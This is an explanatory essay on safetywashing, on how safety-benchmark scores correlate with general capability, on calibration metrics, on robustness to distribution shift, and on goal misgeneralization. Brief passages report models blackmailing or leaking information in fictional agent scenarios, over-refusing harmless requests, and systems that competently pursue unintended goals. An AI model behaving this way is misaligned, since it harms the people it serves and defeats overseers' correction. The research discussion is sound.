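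### Differential safety progress and safetywashing

Differential safety progress means safety gains beyond those that come with general improvement. It resembles effective robustness, but with general capability in place of ordinary accuracy. AugMix illustrates this kind of progress, since it reduced errors on corrupted images far more than on clean ones. Ren and colleagues cite AugMix, PixMix and "The Many Faces of Robustness" as work that produced differential progress. All three are about distribution shift, so the paper's doubts about the topic as a whole don't rule out differential progress from particular methods.

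Adam Scholl used the word "safetywashing" as the title of a post on the forum LessWrong in July 2022, before Ren and colleagues' paper. Ren and colleagues use it for presenting capability gains as safety gains, even if nobody intends to mislead. This can happen because work by a well-known safety team tends to get the safety label by default, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants reserved for safety.

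One of their examples is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions leave out the facts needed to answer them, so a biased model may rely on a stereotype instead. The other half supply the facts, which makes them close to a reading test, and BBQ includes them for comparison. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these questions closely follow general capability, yet developers such as Google DeepMind have reported these scores as safety results.

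Accusations of safetywashing are hard to settle without a measurement. A commenter on the forum post *Beware safety washing* contrasted the term with greenwashing, since anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions but there is no agreed standard of AI safety.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had tried to supply a standard with a questionnaire for researchers who say their work reduces existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might speed up capabilities. They also answer whether it advances any of a long list of general goals, and whether it improves safety only "as a consequence of" advancing other capabilities. Classification is one of the general goals, so a researcher who made a tumour classifier work at a new hospital would have to answer yes to the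 question about those goals. But researchers fill in the form about their own work, and a fluent writer can argue most cases either way. Ren and colleagues wanted to use a numerical measure instead of written arguments.

### From benchmark scores to a correlation

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then found the first principal component, which is the set of weights v, of total length 1, for which the weighted sums differ most between models. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, its capability score is

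Sᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ vⱼ.

This number captured 70.8% of the variance across all 12 columns for 26 chat models and 78.3% for 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Any table of scores has a first component, but it would capture far less of the variance if the benchmarks were unrelated.

Later evidence mostly supports this step. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies whose results differ. One found a single factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, and the other found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Because these factors are correlated, one score is a reasonable summary, but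 it hides some differences between models.

The last step is to compare the capability scores with scores on a safety benchmark, turned so that higher means safer. Ren and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. They write it as a percentage, so 100% means that both tests put the models in the same order and −100% means opposite orders. The table applies the method to four invented models.

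| | A | B | C | D | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% | |
| Mathematics test | 20% | 40% | 30% | 70% | |
| Capability score | −1.65 | −0.45 | 0.07 | 2.03 | |
| Accuracy on reworded questions | 30% | 45% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Attacks resisted | 60% | 70% | 40% | 50% | −60% |
| Harmless requests answered | 90.1% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 100% |

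Because there are only two capability tests, the first principal component weights them equally. It captures 88% of the variance. On attacks, each of the four models has a rank that differs by 2 from its capability rank, so Σd² is 16 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

The correlation also doesn't measure how much the models' scores differ. In the bottom row of the invented results, capability predicts the order perfectly, but the scores are nearly the same. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a benchmark as open to safetywashing if it has both a high correlation and a steep slope, since a gain of 0.3 points is too small to advertise. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post summarising the study, objected that the paper never defines "slope" and suggested reporting how much scores vary between models instead.

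Suppose a new training method adds ten points to every model's accuracy on reworded questions and changes nothing else. That would be differential progress, but the correlation would still be 100%. Ren and colleagues' method describes a benchmark across existing models. To judge a training method, researchers still have to compare a model with and without it, as Taori and colleagues did for relative robustness.

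Ren and colleagues also report a compute correlation, which replaces the capability score with the amount of calculation used in training. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models, many of them from the rule that the number of training operations is about 6 × parameters × training tokens (words or parts of words). By this rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The compute and capability correlations mostly agree, because the capability score has a 96.5% correlation with compute among base models.

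They call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Correlations between pairs of their capability benchmarks average 67.5% for chat models. They do not derive the 40% threshold from these figures, so it is best read as a convention.

### Results for robustness

About half of all the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with capability. The robustness benchmarks covered almost the whole range.

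| Test | Models | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Image classifiers | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Chat models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Chat models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Chat models | 45.8% |
| Attacks written by people | Chat models | −31.4% |
| Optimised attacks, two kinds | Chat models | −28.4% and −42.8% |
| Optimised attacks | Image classifiers | −41.8% |

ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Its makers built it in rounds, looking for examples that the leading models of the time, such as BERT, got wrong. ImageNet-A was made in a similar way, from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Ren and colleagues think both may have measured something distinct from general capability in older models but no longer do. That fits how the sets were made, since there is no particular reason to expect a much stronger model to make the same mistakes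 as BERT or ResNet-50. ANLI correlates more strongly with the capability score than MATH does, even though MATH, a set of competition problems, is part of that score. MATH's correlation with it is only 61.5%.

AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an older language benchmark, and adds typing errors, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences chosen to mislead BERT and a similar model. Its correlation with general capability is 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the unaltered GLUE questions. The changes therefore did not make the benchmark measure something different, and the AdvGLUE correlation alone does not show that robustness to rewording comes with capability.

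The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to resist fewer attacks. For image classifiers, the choice of models probably contributed to this. Ordinary classifiers get almost nothing right under the optimised attack, so Ren and colleagues used a separate list made up almost entirely of classifiers trained to resist attacks. It includes 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained against attacks of different kinds and strengths. Such training often lowers ordinary accuracy, which would produce a negative correlation among versions of the same network. The 97.9% for ImageNet-A comes from standard classifiers, so it differs from the −41.8% in the models used as well as the test.

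### How the metric decides the answer

Whether calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, follows capability depends on which of two common metrics one uses. On MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with chat models' accuracy, while root mean square (RMS) calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. (These are correlations with accuracy on the same dataset, not with the capability score.)

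The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be right. Its simplest version looks only at the model's confidence c in the answer it chose. Let p be the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. A right answer has squared error (1 − c)² and a wrong one has c², so the average is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

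Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second term is refinement, which shrinks as accuracy rises if the model is right more than half the time at every level of confidence.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident, so it is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. Its Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09, or about 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. A developer could report that score as progress in calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

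Ren and colleagues conclude that RMS calibration error should replace the Brier score. They accept that the Brier score may be fair for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, because accuracy then stays roughly fixed. But RMS calibration error omits refinement, the part of the Brier score that depends on both accuracy and how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has no RMS calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers a person should check.

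The correlation between RMS error and capability is also less consistently low than the headline figures suggest. It was 38.6% on medical exam questions and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects. The PIQA figure is above the paper's threshold for "low", but it dropped to −7.0% when the researchers rescaled each model's confidence in a standard way. All of these tests used ordinary data, so they do not show whether capability correlates with calibration on unfamiliar data, which is what Amodei and colleagues had asked for.

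### How much of this concerns distribution shift

Ren and colleagues base the capability score for language models on 12 benchmarks, but for image classifiers they use only ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy in classifying 1,000 kinds of object does not measure general knowledge and reasoning. The 97.9% correlation for ImageNet-A is therefore one more example of ordinary accuracy predicting accuracy under shift.

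ImageNet-A was also the only test of unusual but unaltered photographs. The study did not include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or any of the WILDS datasets, and it left out anomaly detection because it lacked well-established benchmarks. The result would probably have varied by dataset. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but it was a poor predictor for tumour images from an unseen hospital. The choice of classifiers would also have mattered, because CLIP scored far higher on ImageNet-R than a standard classifier with equal ImageNet accuracy. A sample with many CLIP models would therefore have shown a weaker correlation on ImageNet-R than one without them.

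Ren and colleagues also say that robustness research drifted away from metrics that control for accuracy. Their early example is Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative corruption error, which subtracts a classifier's error on clean images, and their later example is the paper that introduced CLIP. Two papers are thin evidence of a trend, and the CLIP paper is an odd choice because it reports effective robustness, which controls for ImageNet accuracy. AugMix and PixMix would have been better examples because their main result on ImageNet-C is mean corruption error, which falls when a classifier improves overall. Ren and colleagues conclude that norms about how to use a metric are too weak, and that a benchmark's design should control for capability from the start, as RMS calibration error does.

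### Which models are in the sample

A correlation across models depends on which models the researchers chose. Suppose one developer made models A and B in the table of invented models, and another made C and D. Of each developer's two models, the more capable one resists more attacks. The correlation across all four is negative (−60%) only because the second developer's models are more capable and less resistant overall.

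The real sample had only 26 models. If they had been drawn at random, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 40% would run from roughly 0% to 69%, which means that many of the benchmarks near the 40% cutoff could belong on either side of it. The models were not drawn at random, since eight are Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. All had public weights and were released in 2024 or earlier, and the strongest were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. When Ren and colleagues recalculated the scores with GPT-4o included, it scored clearly higher than all the others.

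The correlation with general capability also depends on training. For one kind of optimised attack, it was −78.7% for base models and −42.8% for chat models. The forum summary also reports that TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, seemed less closely tied to scale when models were weaker than it is now.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of the paper that the correlations depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen. That version uses 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks, and it reports a correlation of 58% for AdvGLUE++, compared with 45.8% in the longer version. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and harmful conduct in text adventure games, the conference version reports correlations of 46%, 48% and 55% for its three measures, which would mean that capability reduces power-seeking. The longer version reports −46.1%, −49.9% and −52.9%,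 which would mean the opposite. The similar sizes suggest that one version scored the test the wrong way round.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied similar methods to up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One of their safety benchmarks was R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. They scored the same answers in several ways, and the link with capability again depended on the metric.

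| R-Judge metric, 20 models | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the benchmark's headline score | 76% | 62% |
| Average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 71% | 49% |
| Accuracy on safe records only | 16% | 7% |

A model could get a perfect score on the last metric by calling every record safe, even though that metric appears most distinct from capability. F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, has the opposite fault. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers.

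Wang and colleagues also show that correlations are unstable when few models are tested. The correlation between accuracy on safe records and MMLU fell from 85% with their first nine models to 16% with 20. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −64% with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 2% with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction.

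Their results also support the worry about developers. They gave models fictional scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the 21 original models with capability scores, the more capable ones tended to behave worse (a correlation of −44%). Across 40 models, the correlation was −16%, though the difference between the two samples could be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation varied in sign and averaged −14%. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety in ways that MMLU and GPQA do not measure.

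### Adjusting safety scores for capability

Researchers could adjust a model's safety score for its capability, as effective robustness adjusts for ordinary accuracy, but a single score may not be enough to measure safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. In the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained only 47% of the variance, compared with 70.8% for capability. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of −67% to −77% between scores on the two kinds of benchmark. An average of several refusal tests can therefore rise because a model refuses everything.

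Some organisations now report capability and safety side by side. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first on capability but behind other leading models on safety, and ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a close second on capability and first on safety. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Reporting the two separately makes it harder to present one kind of gain as the other, but it does not show how safe a model of a given capability should be.

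Studies of AI agents differ on how safety relates to general capability, partly because they measure different things. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour was only weakly related to their rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. But Ren and colleagues had tested an earlier form of that rating as an *alignment* benchmark and found a capabilities correlation of 62.1%. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that agents that followed instructions better generally also behaved more safely on long computer tasks, but it measured safety only in runs where the agent carried out the task.

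*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language combinations, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −47%). After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −3%, so a given model was not noticeably safer in the languages it handled unusually well. But removing the averages also removes the differences between models, so this does not answer Ren and colleagues' question.

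A benchmark whose scores barely correlate with capability may still be a poor test of safety. Scores assigned by coin toss would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation may reflect too little data or a test of something else. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found significant shortcomings across 210 safety benchmarks. Better evidence would be two separate tests of the same safety property whose results still agree after researchers adjust for capability.

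Wang and colleagues found one such case. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm had a 72% correlation with refusing harmful requests under attack, after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. The margin of error was wide, from 17% to 97%, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The correlation still suggests that compliance with harmful requests is a stable trait that the two knowledge tests do not capture. The nearest equivalent result for distribution shift is less encouraging. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to artificial corruptions poorly predicted effective robustness on new photographs.

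## Whether gains that come with capability can count as safety progress

A sceptic can agree that better performance on unfamiliar data prevents harm and still deny that research on it is safety research. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) imagined someone who trains a model on ten times as much data, sees a safety score go up, and writes a paper claiming to have improved safety. Hendrycks doubted that this would do much for safety in particular, because the score had risen as a side effect of the model becoming smarter in general.

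Applied to distribution shift, the doubt becomes an argument with three premises:

1. Performance on out-of-distribution data rises with capability.
2. Whatever rises with capability will improve anyway.
3. Work counts as safety progress only if it adds to what would happen anyway.

Therefore, most work on distribution shift does not count as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues supply much of the material for this argument but do not draw its conclusion, since they count AugMix and PixMix as differential progress. The argument combines a finding about existing models, a forecast, and a rule about what to call progress, and people can dispute each separately.

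### A trend across models and the effect of one method

Comparisons of many models show that performance under shift rises with capability, with exceptions such as the tumour images. Even where the trend is strong, it mostly describes what happens when developers build larger models or train them for longer, so it doesn't predict the effect of changing one part of the training. Richer countries have fewer deaths from measles, but a vaccination programme can reduce those deaths in a poor country without making it richer. Group DRO likewise raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds while lowering average accuracy, so general improvement can't explain its gain.

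The failure of a robustness method doesn't show whether a successful one would count as safety progress. A sceptic can reply that the conclusion is only about *most* work, and that no special method clearly beat well-tuned ordinary training in DomainBed. But that result is a different reason for discounting the work, because a method that fails is not safety progress by any definition.

Hendrycks recommends reporting a safety metric alongside a general capability metric for each method and showing a distinct improvement in the safety metric. This is easy for topics such as trojan detection, because a better detector of trojans (harmful behaviours that an attacker has hidden in a model) does not make the model better at writing code. It is harder for robustness to distribution shift, because the safety metric is usually accuracy, which also measures general classification. Hendrycks lists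 general classification among the capabilities that safety researchers should leave to others.

The correlation between capability and robustness may partly reflect earlier safety work. Suppose researchers invent a training step that improves robustness, and every developer adopts it. Newer models will then be both more capable and more robust than older ones, and someone comparing them could wrongly attribute all of the added robustness to capability, when the training step produced some of it.

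### What commercial incentives pay for

The forecast that robustness will improve anyway depends on someone continuing to fund robustness research. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) argued that companies will. The post rates ten research areas by how much contributions to them help with existential safety, which Critch defines as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. It also rates how neglected each area was or would be, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what was needed.

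| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Learning human preferences | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch gives two reasons for the score of 1/10. He thinks progress on robustness will mostly help companies deploy more AI faster. He also thinks researchers in the area seldom reflect deeply on society and human values, which leaves the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of what it helps to build. He uses the argument about incentives separately, to explain the neglect scores. Companies cannot release AI products that break down in new conditions, so short-sighted commercial motives push strongly for robustness, and he doubts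 the problem will ever be neglected.

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, so his reasons matter more than the numbers. His complaint about unreflective researchers is the weaker reason. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on the post, found it plausible but asked what bad consequences Critch had in mind. He also asked whether the complaint was about the value of the research or only about the value of spending time with the people who do it. Critch thought the area would be more useful if researchers paid attention to settings with many AI systems and institutions, and he praised Tom Dietterich's work connecting robust AI with robust human organisations.

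Companies have a commercial reason to make a product good enough to pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits. A commenter called Nisan did not believe that this standard would be high enough to prevent a catastrophe, and expected companies to release systems with "slipshod alignment". Nisan was writing about alignment research, which Critch also expected to speed up deployment, but the same doubt applies to robustness research. Better techniques could strengthen the case for regulation, because a company could no longer say that a safer product was impossible.

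For robustness, this suggests that the incentive depends on the kind of failure. A company loses money when its product often fails customers in ways they notice, but it loses much less when failures are rare, hard to trace, or harmful mainly to people who are not its customers. A moderation company may be satisfied with a comment filter that is accurate on average, even if it does badly on comments that mention a particular group. Critch would probably accept much of this, since he rates other areas highly for helping to meet demands that markets do not. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an interview about his wider agenda, the host came away thinking it was crucial to know which safety problems industry would solve by itself.

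### Tolerable failure rates

Something can improve every year and still not be good enough when people start to depend on it. A calculation by Critch shows how demanding the standard can be. Suppose companies carry out some AI operation a million times, and a single failure would be catastrophic. If p is the average (geometric mean) probability that one operation is safe, the probability that all of them are safe is p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For this to reach even 55%, p must be about 99.99994%, which allows roughly six failures in ten million operations.

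Testing can't easily establish a rate that low. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand safe trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that it is below six in ten million would take about five million trials without a failure. The bound also assumes that later uses resemble the trials. In a note to the calculation, Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting and the setting is changing. He calls this a special case of out-of-distribution robustness. It is the main reason he thinks the subject is worth learning about despite the low score.

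The timing of improvement matters too. Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses and ordinary progress halves its failure rate every year. It will take about 14 years to reach a tolerable rate of six failures in ten million. If the company releases it after five years, it will fail about 310 times in every million uses. A robustness method that cuts failures tenfold would reduce that to about 31, or let the system reach the tolerable rate a little over three years sooner. Both benefits are possible even if robustness and capability are almost perfectly correlated.

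The benefit shrinks as ordinary progress speeds up. If failure rates were already falling tenfold every year, the same method would bring the date forward by only one year. A sceptic who expects very fast progress therefore has more reason to leave robustness to developers, provided those developers wait until failure rates are tolerable before releasing anything.

### Added effect and total harm

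The rule that safety progress must add to what would happen anyway is a criterion of added effect. Under this criterion, work counts as safety progress only if less harm occurs than would have occurred without it. Under a criterion of lower total harm, the world only has to have become less dangerous. The two criteria can give different results, as in these invented figures.

| Harm this year | Harm next year without the work | Harm next year with the work | Has total harm fallen? | Has the work reduced harm? |
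|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | Yes | No, it has added harm |

For someone deciding what to work on, added effect is the better criterion. In the case in the top row, a safety researcher could have spent the year on something else without making the world less safe. This is the main strength of the sceptical argument, and it explains why Hendrycks wants researchers to look for improvements that scaling will not bring.

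This criterion is less suitable for describing what has happened. Suppose two laboratories independently find the same repair and publish it in the same month. If either had not published it, the other still would have, so neither made a difference by itself. But the repair exists only because these laboratories worked on it, and it would be odd to say that there had been no safety progress. The criterion also depends on what would have happened otherwise, so two people who agree on every measurement can disagree about whether a method counts as safety progress.

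Research that also improves capability can sometimes add more to safety than research that does not. A method reduces harm only if developers use it, and they are most likely to use one that also improves their product. Group DRO lowers ordinary accuracy, whereas AugMix does not. If most developers are unwilling to accept that loss, a method that improves performance and makes models slightly more robust could prevent more harm than an unused method that would make them much more robust.

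A method does not count as safety progress if it merely reproduces what the next model would have done at the same time. But a correlation with capability is not enough to identify such methods. One also has to know what developers would have done otherwise, when they would have done it, and whether they would have adopted the alternative.

### When better systems are used more

Critch's concern about faster deployment adds a complication, because people may use a safer product more. Suppose an AI system makes one harmful error in every 1,000 uses and people use it a million times a year. It then causes 1,000 harmful errors a year. If robustness research cuts the error rate to one in 10,000 but use grows to 20 million a year, the annual total doubles to 2,000, even though each use is ten times safer.

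The yearly number of errors changes by a factor equal to the growth in use divided by the reduction in the error rate. Here that is 20/10, so the number doubles. Whether the research was harmful depends on why use grew and on what people would otherwise have done. The table compares yearly errors with and without the research under three assumptions. The last is that people doing the same tasks themselves make one error in 2,000.

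| Assumption | Errors without the research | Errors with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Use grew only because of the research, and nobody did the new tasks before | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Use would have grown twentyfold anyway | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Use grew only because of the research, and the system took over tasks that people did before | 10,500 | 2,000 |

The research adds 1,000 errors under the top assumption and prevents 18,000 under the middle one. Under the bottom one it prevents 8,500, because people would have made 9,500 errors on the other 19 million tasks. The extra errors under the top assumption might still be worth accepting if the new uses did enough good, but that is a judgement about overall benefit rather than safety.

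Christiano questioned Critch's explanation of why use grows. He thought Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so that better research would bring the release forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its reliability plus its speed passes a threshold. Critch replied that he did more or less assume a fixed level, because reliability so dominates decisions about real technology that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

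Suppose, for example, that a system's reliability and speed both start at 30 points and rise by 5 points a year, and that robustness research adds 10 points to reliability at the start. Under Critch's assumption, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 50, and under Christiano's, when reliability and speed add up to 100.

| | Release | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|
| Without the research, on either assumption | Year 4 | 50 |
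| With the research, on Critch's assumption | Year 2 | 50 |
| With the research, on Christiano's assumption | Year 3 | 55 |

The research speeds up release under both assumptions. Under Christiano's assumption, about half of the gain also remains as better reliability at release.

The effect on safety also depends on what happens after release. If development continues at the same pace, the system in Critch's case has a reliability of 60 in year 4, when it would otherwise have had 50. Society is exposed to a less reliable system for two extra years, then has more reliable ones. The later gain could easily outweigh the earlier harm from ordinary accidents, but the earlier exposure matters much more for a catastrophe that nobody can recover from, and Critch was rating research for its effect on catastrophes of that kind. Even so, he considered robustness research of little direct value to humanity's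 long-term future, and did not object to it for speeding up AI.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the obvious test case for these criteria because a car that fails in unfamiliar conditions can kill someone. They are also the example used to support the claim that robustness is just capability.

Waymo (2023), Alphabet's driverless car company, counted two collisions of the kind people report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. Its service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In September 2026, Waymo published crash data for more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June. It estimated that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% corresponds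 to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026.

In March 2026, Waymo had reported the same 82% reduction over 170 million miles. Since the reduction stayed the same as the mileage grew, injury crashes involving its cars probably grew roughly in proportion. This resembles the invented example, except that the cars often replace human drivers. If a driverless mile carries 18% of the injury risk of a human-driven mile, total injuries fall as long as more than 18% of the driverless miles replace human-driven miles of average risk. The other miles may come from trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or from cars travelling empty between passengers.

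An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes. It examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Companies must report small bumps that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers counted only the more serious incidents. They judged 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles to be serious enough to count, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The figures include crashes that the Waymo car did not cause.

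The comparison probably overstates the cars' advantage somewhat. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes at lower speeds are usually less severe. The human average also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or distracted. But the choice of streets alone can't easily explain a reduction this large. The average driver is also a reasonable comparison for total harm, since passengers would otherwise travel with drivers of every kind.

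The results are less clear as evidence about distribution shift. The cars' crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Waymo was newer to Austin and still testing there, so unfamiliar roads are one possible explanation, but the cars had driven too few miles there for anyone to be confident of it. Crashes in the dark made up a larger share of the cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, even though some of the cars' sensors do not need visible light.

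Waymo also prevents many shifts instead of making its cars cope with them. Analysts cautioned that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal records showed no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction. The crash statistics therefore measure the whole service, including decisions about where not to drive, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from robustness.

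These cars are safety progress if the measure is total harm, whatever share of the gain came from general improvements in perception and planning. Robustness research by outside safety researchers may have added little to that gain, because Waymo needed reliable cars to have a business. The pause on freeways supports Critch's view that reliability dominates decisions about release in an industry where failures are visible and the company reports its crashes to a regulator, but it is weaker evidence about products whose failures are harder to see.

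The disagreement also depends on which kind of safety is at issue. Critch's score of 1/10 concerns only existential safety. It does not exclude robustness from AI safety, which Critch explicitly defines to include the safety of self-driving cars. Similarly, under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*, preventing collisions by autonomous vehicles or increasing the general competence of AI systems does not automatically count as existential safety research. Either can count if it belongs to a coherent plan for applying the results to existential risk. The definition also includes interpretability research that helps people analyse whether a system could cause a catastrophe in "a potentially different distribution of situations", so it can cover work on distribution shift.

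### Reliable systems with harmful users

The passenger, the company and other road users mostly want the same thing from a driverless car, but when a criminal uses a model to break into computer networks, greater reliability helps the criminal. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step on an unfamiliar network 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). If better robustness raises that to 98% per step, it succeeds in about 82% (0.98¹⁰). This large improvement in performance under shift makes the expected harm from each attempt more than seven times as high.

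Such a model does what its user intends, but not what its developer or the public intends. A claim that robustness improves safety therefore has to specify which behaviour is robust. Christiano describes the goal of the research as ensuring that a system consistently has some property P when people can test for P only during training. Making P more robust improves safety if P is refusing to help break into networks, but reduces it if P is breaking into them. A model could have either property without the other.

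Christiano used this description to question Critch's low score. He argued that if developers can recognise harmful behaviour in training, then keeping it absent in new situations is a large part of the safety problem. He thought Critch might regard this as the easy part, perhaps because testing for P is much harder. Another commenter connected robustness to the work Critch values most, showing that public demands on AI companies are feasible. To meet a demand that AI systems not deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human, for example, developers would first train a system on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They would then need robustness research to make the acceptable behaviour hold in every situation.

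Broad training can make harmful and harmless skills more reliable together, and general measures of accuracy under shift do not distinguish between the two. This is a concern whether the harmful aim is the user's or the system's own.

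## Systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal

A system can acquire a harmful aim without anyone giving it one. Several goals may lead to the same behaviour in training, so people may not notice that the system has learned the wrong one until conditions change. This can cause goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Better general performance may not fix this problem and can make it worse.

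When developers score a news recommender on clicks, they reward the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, and notes that a system can learn the wrong goal even if its designers specify the right one perfectly. This second fault is goal misgeneralization, and both can occur in the same system.

### Robustness of ability and robustness of goal

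Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness on two axes instead of one. The capability axis measures whether a system's skills carry over to a new situation, and the alignment axis measures whether it still uses them for the intended goal. Mikulik and colleagues developed the idea while writing about learned systems that search for ways to achieve an objective.

Later researchers dropped the assumption of an inner search. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants anything.

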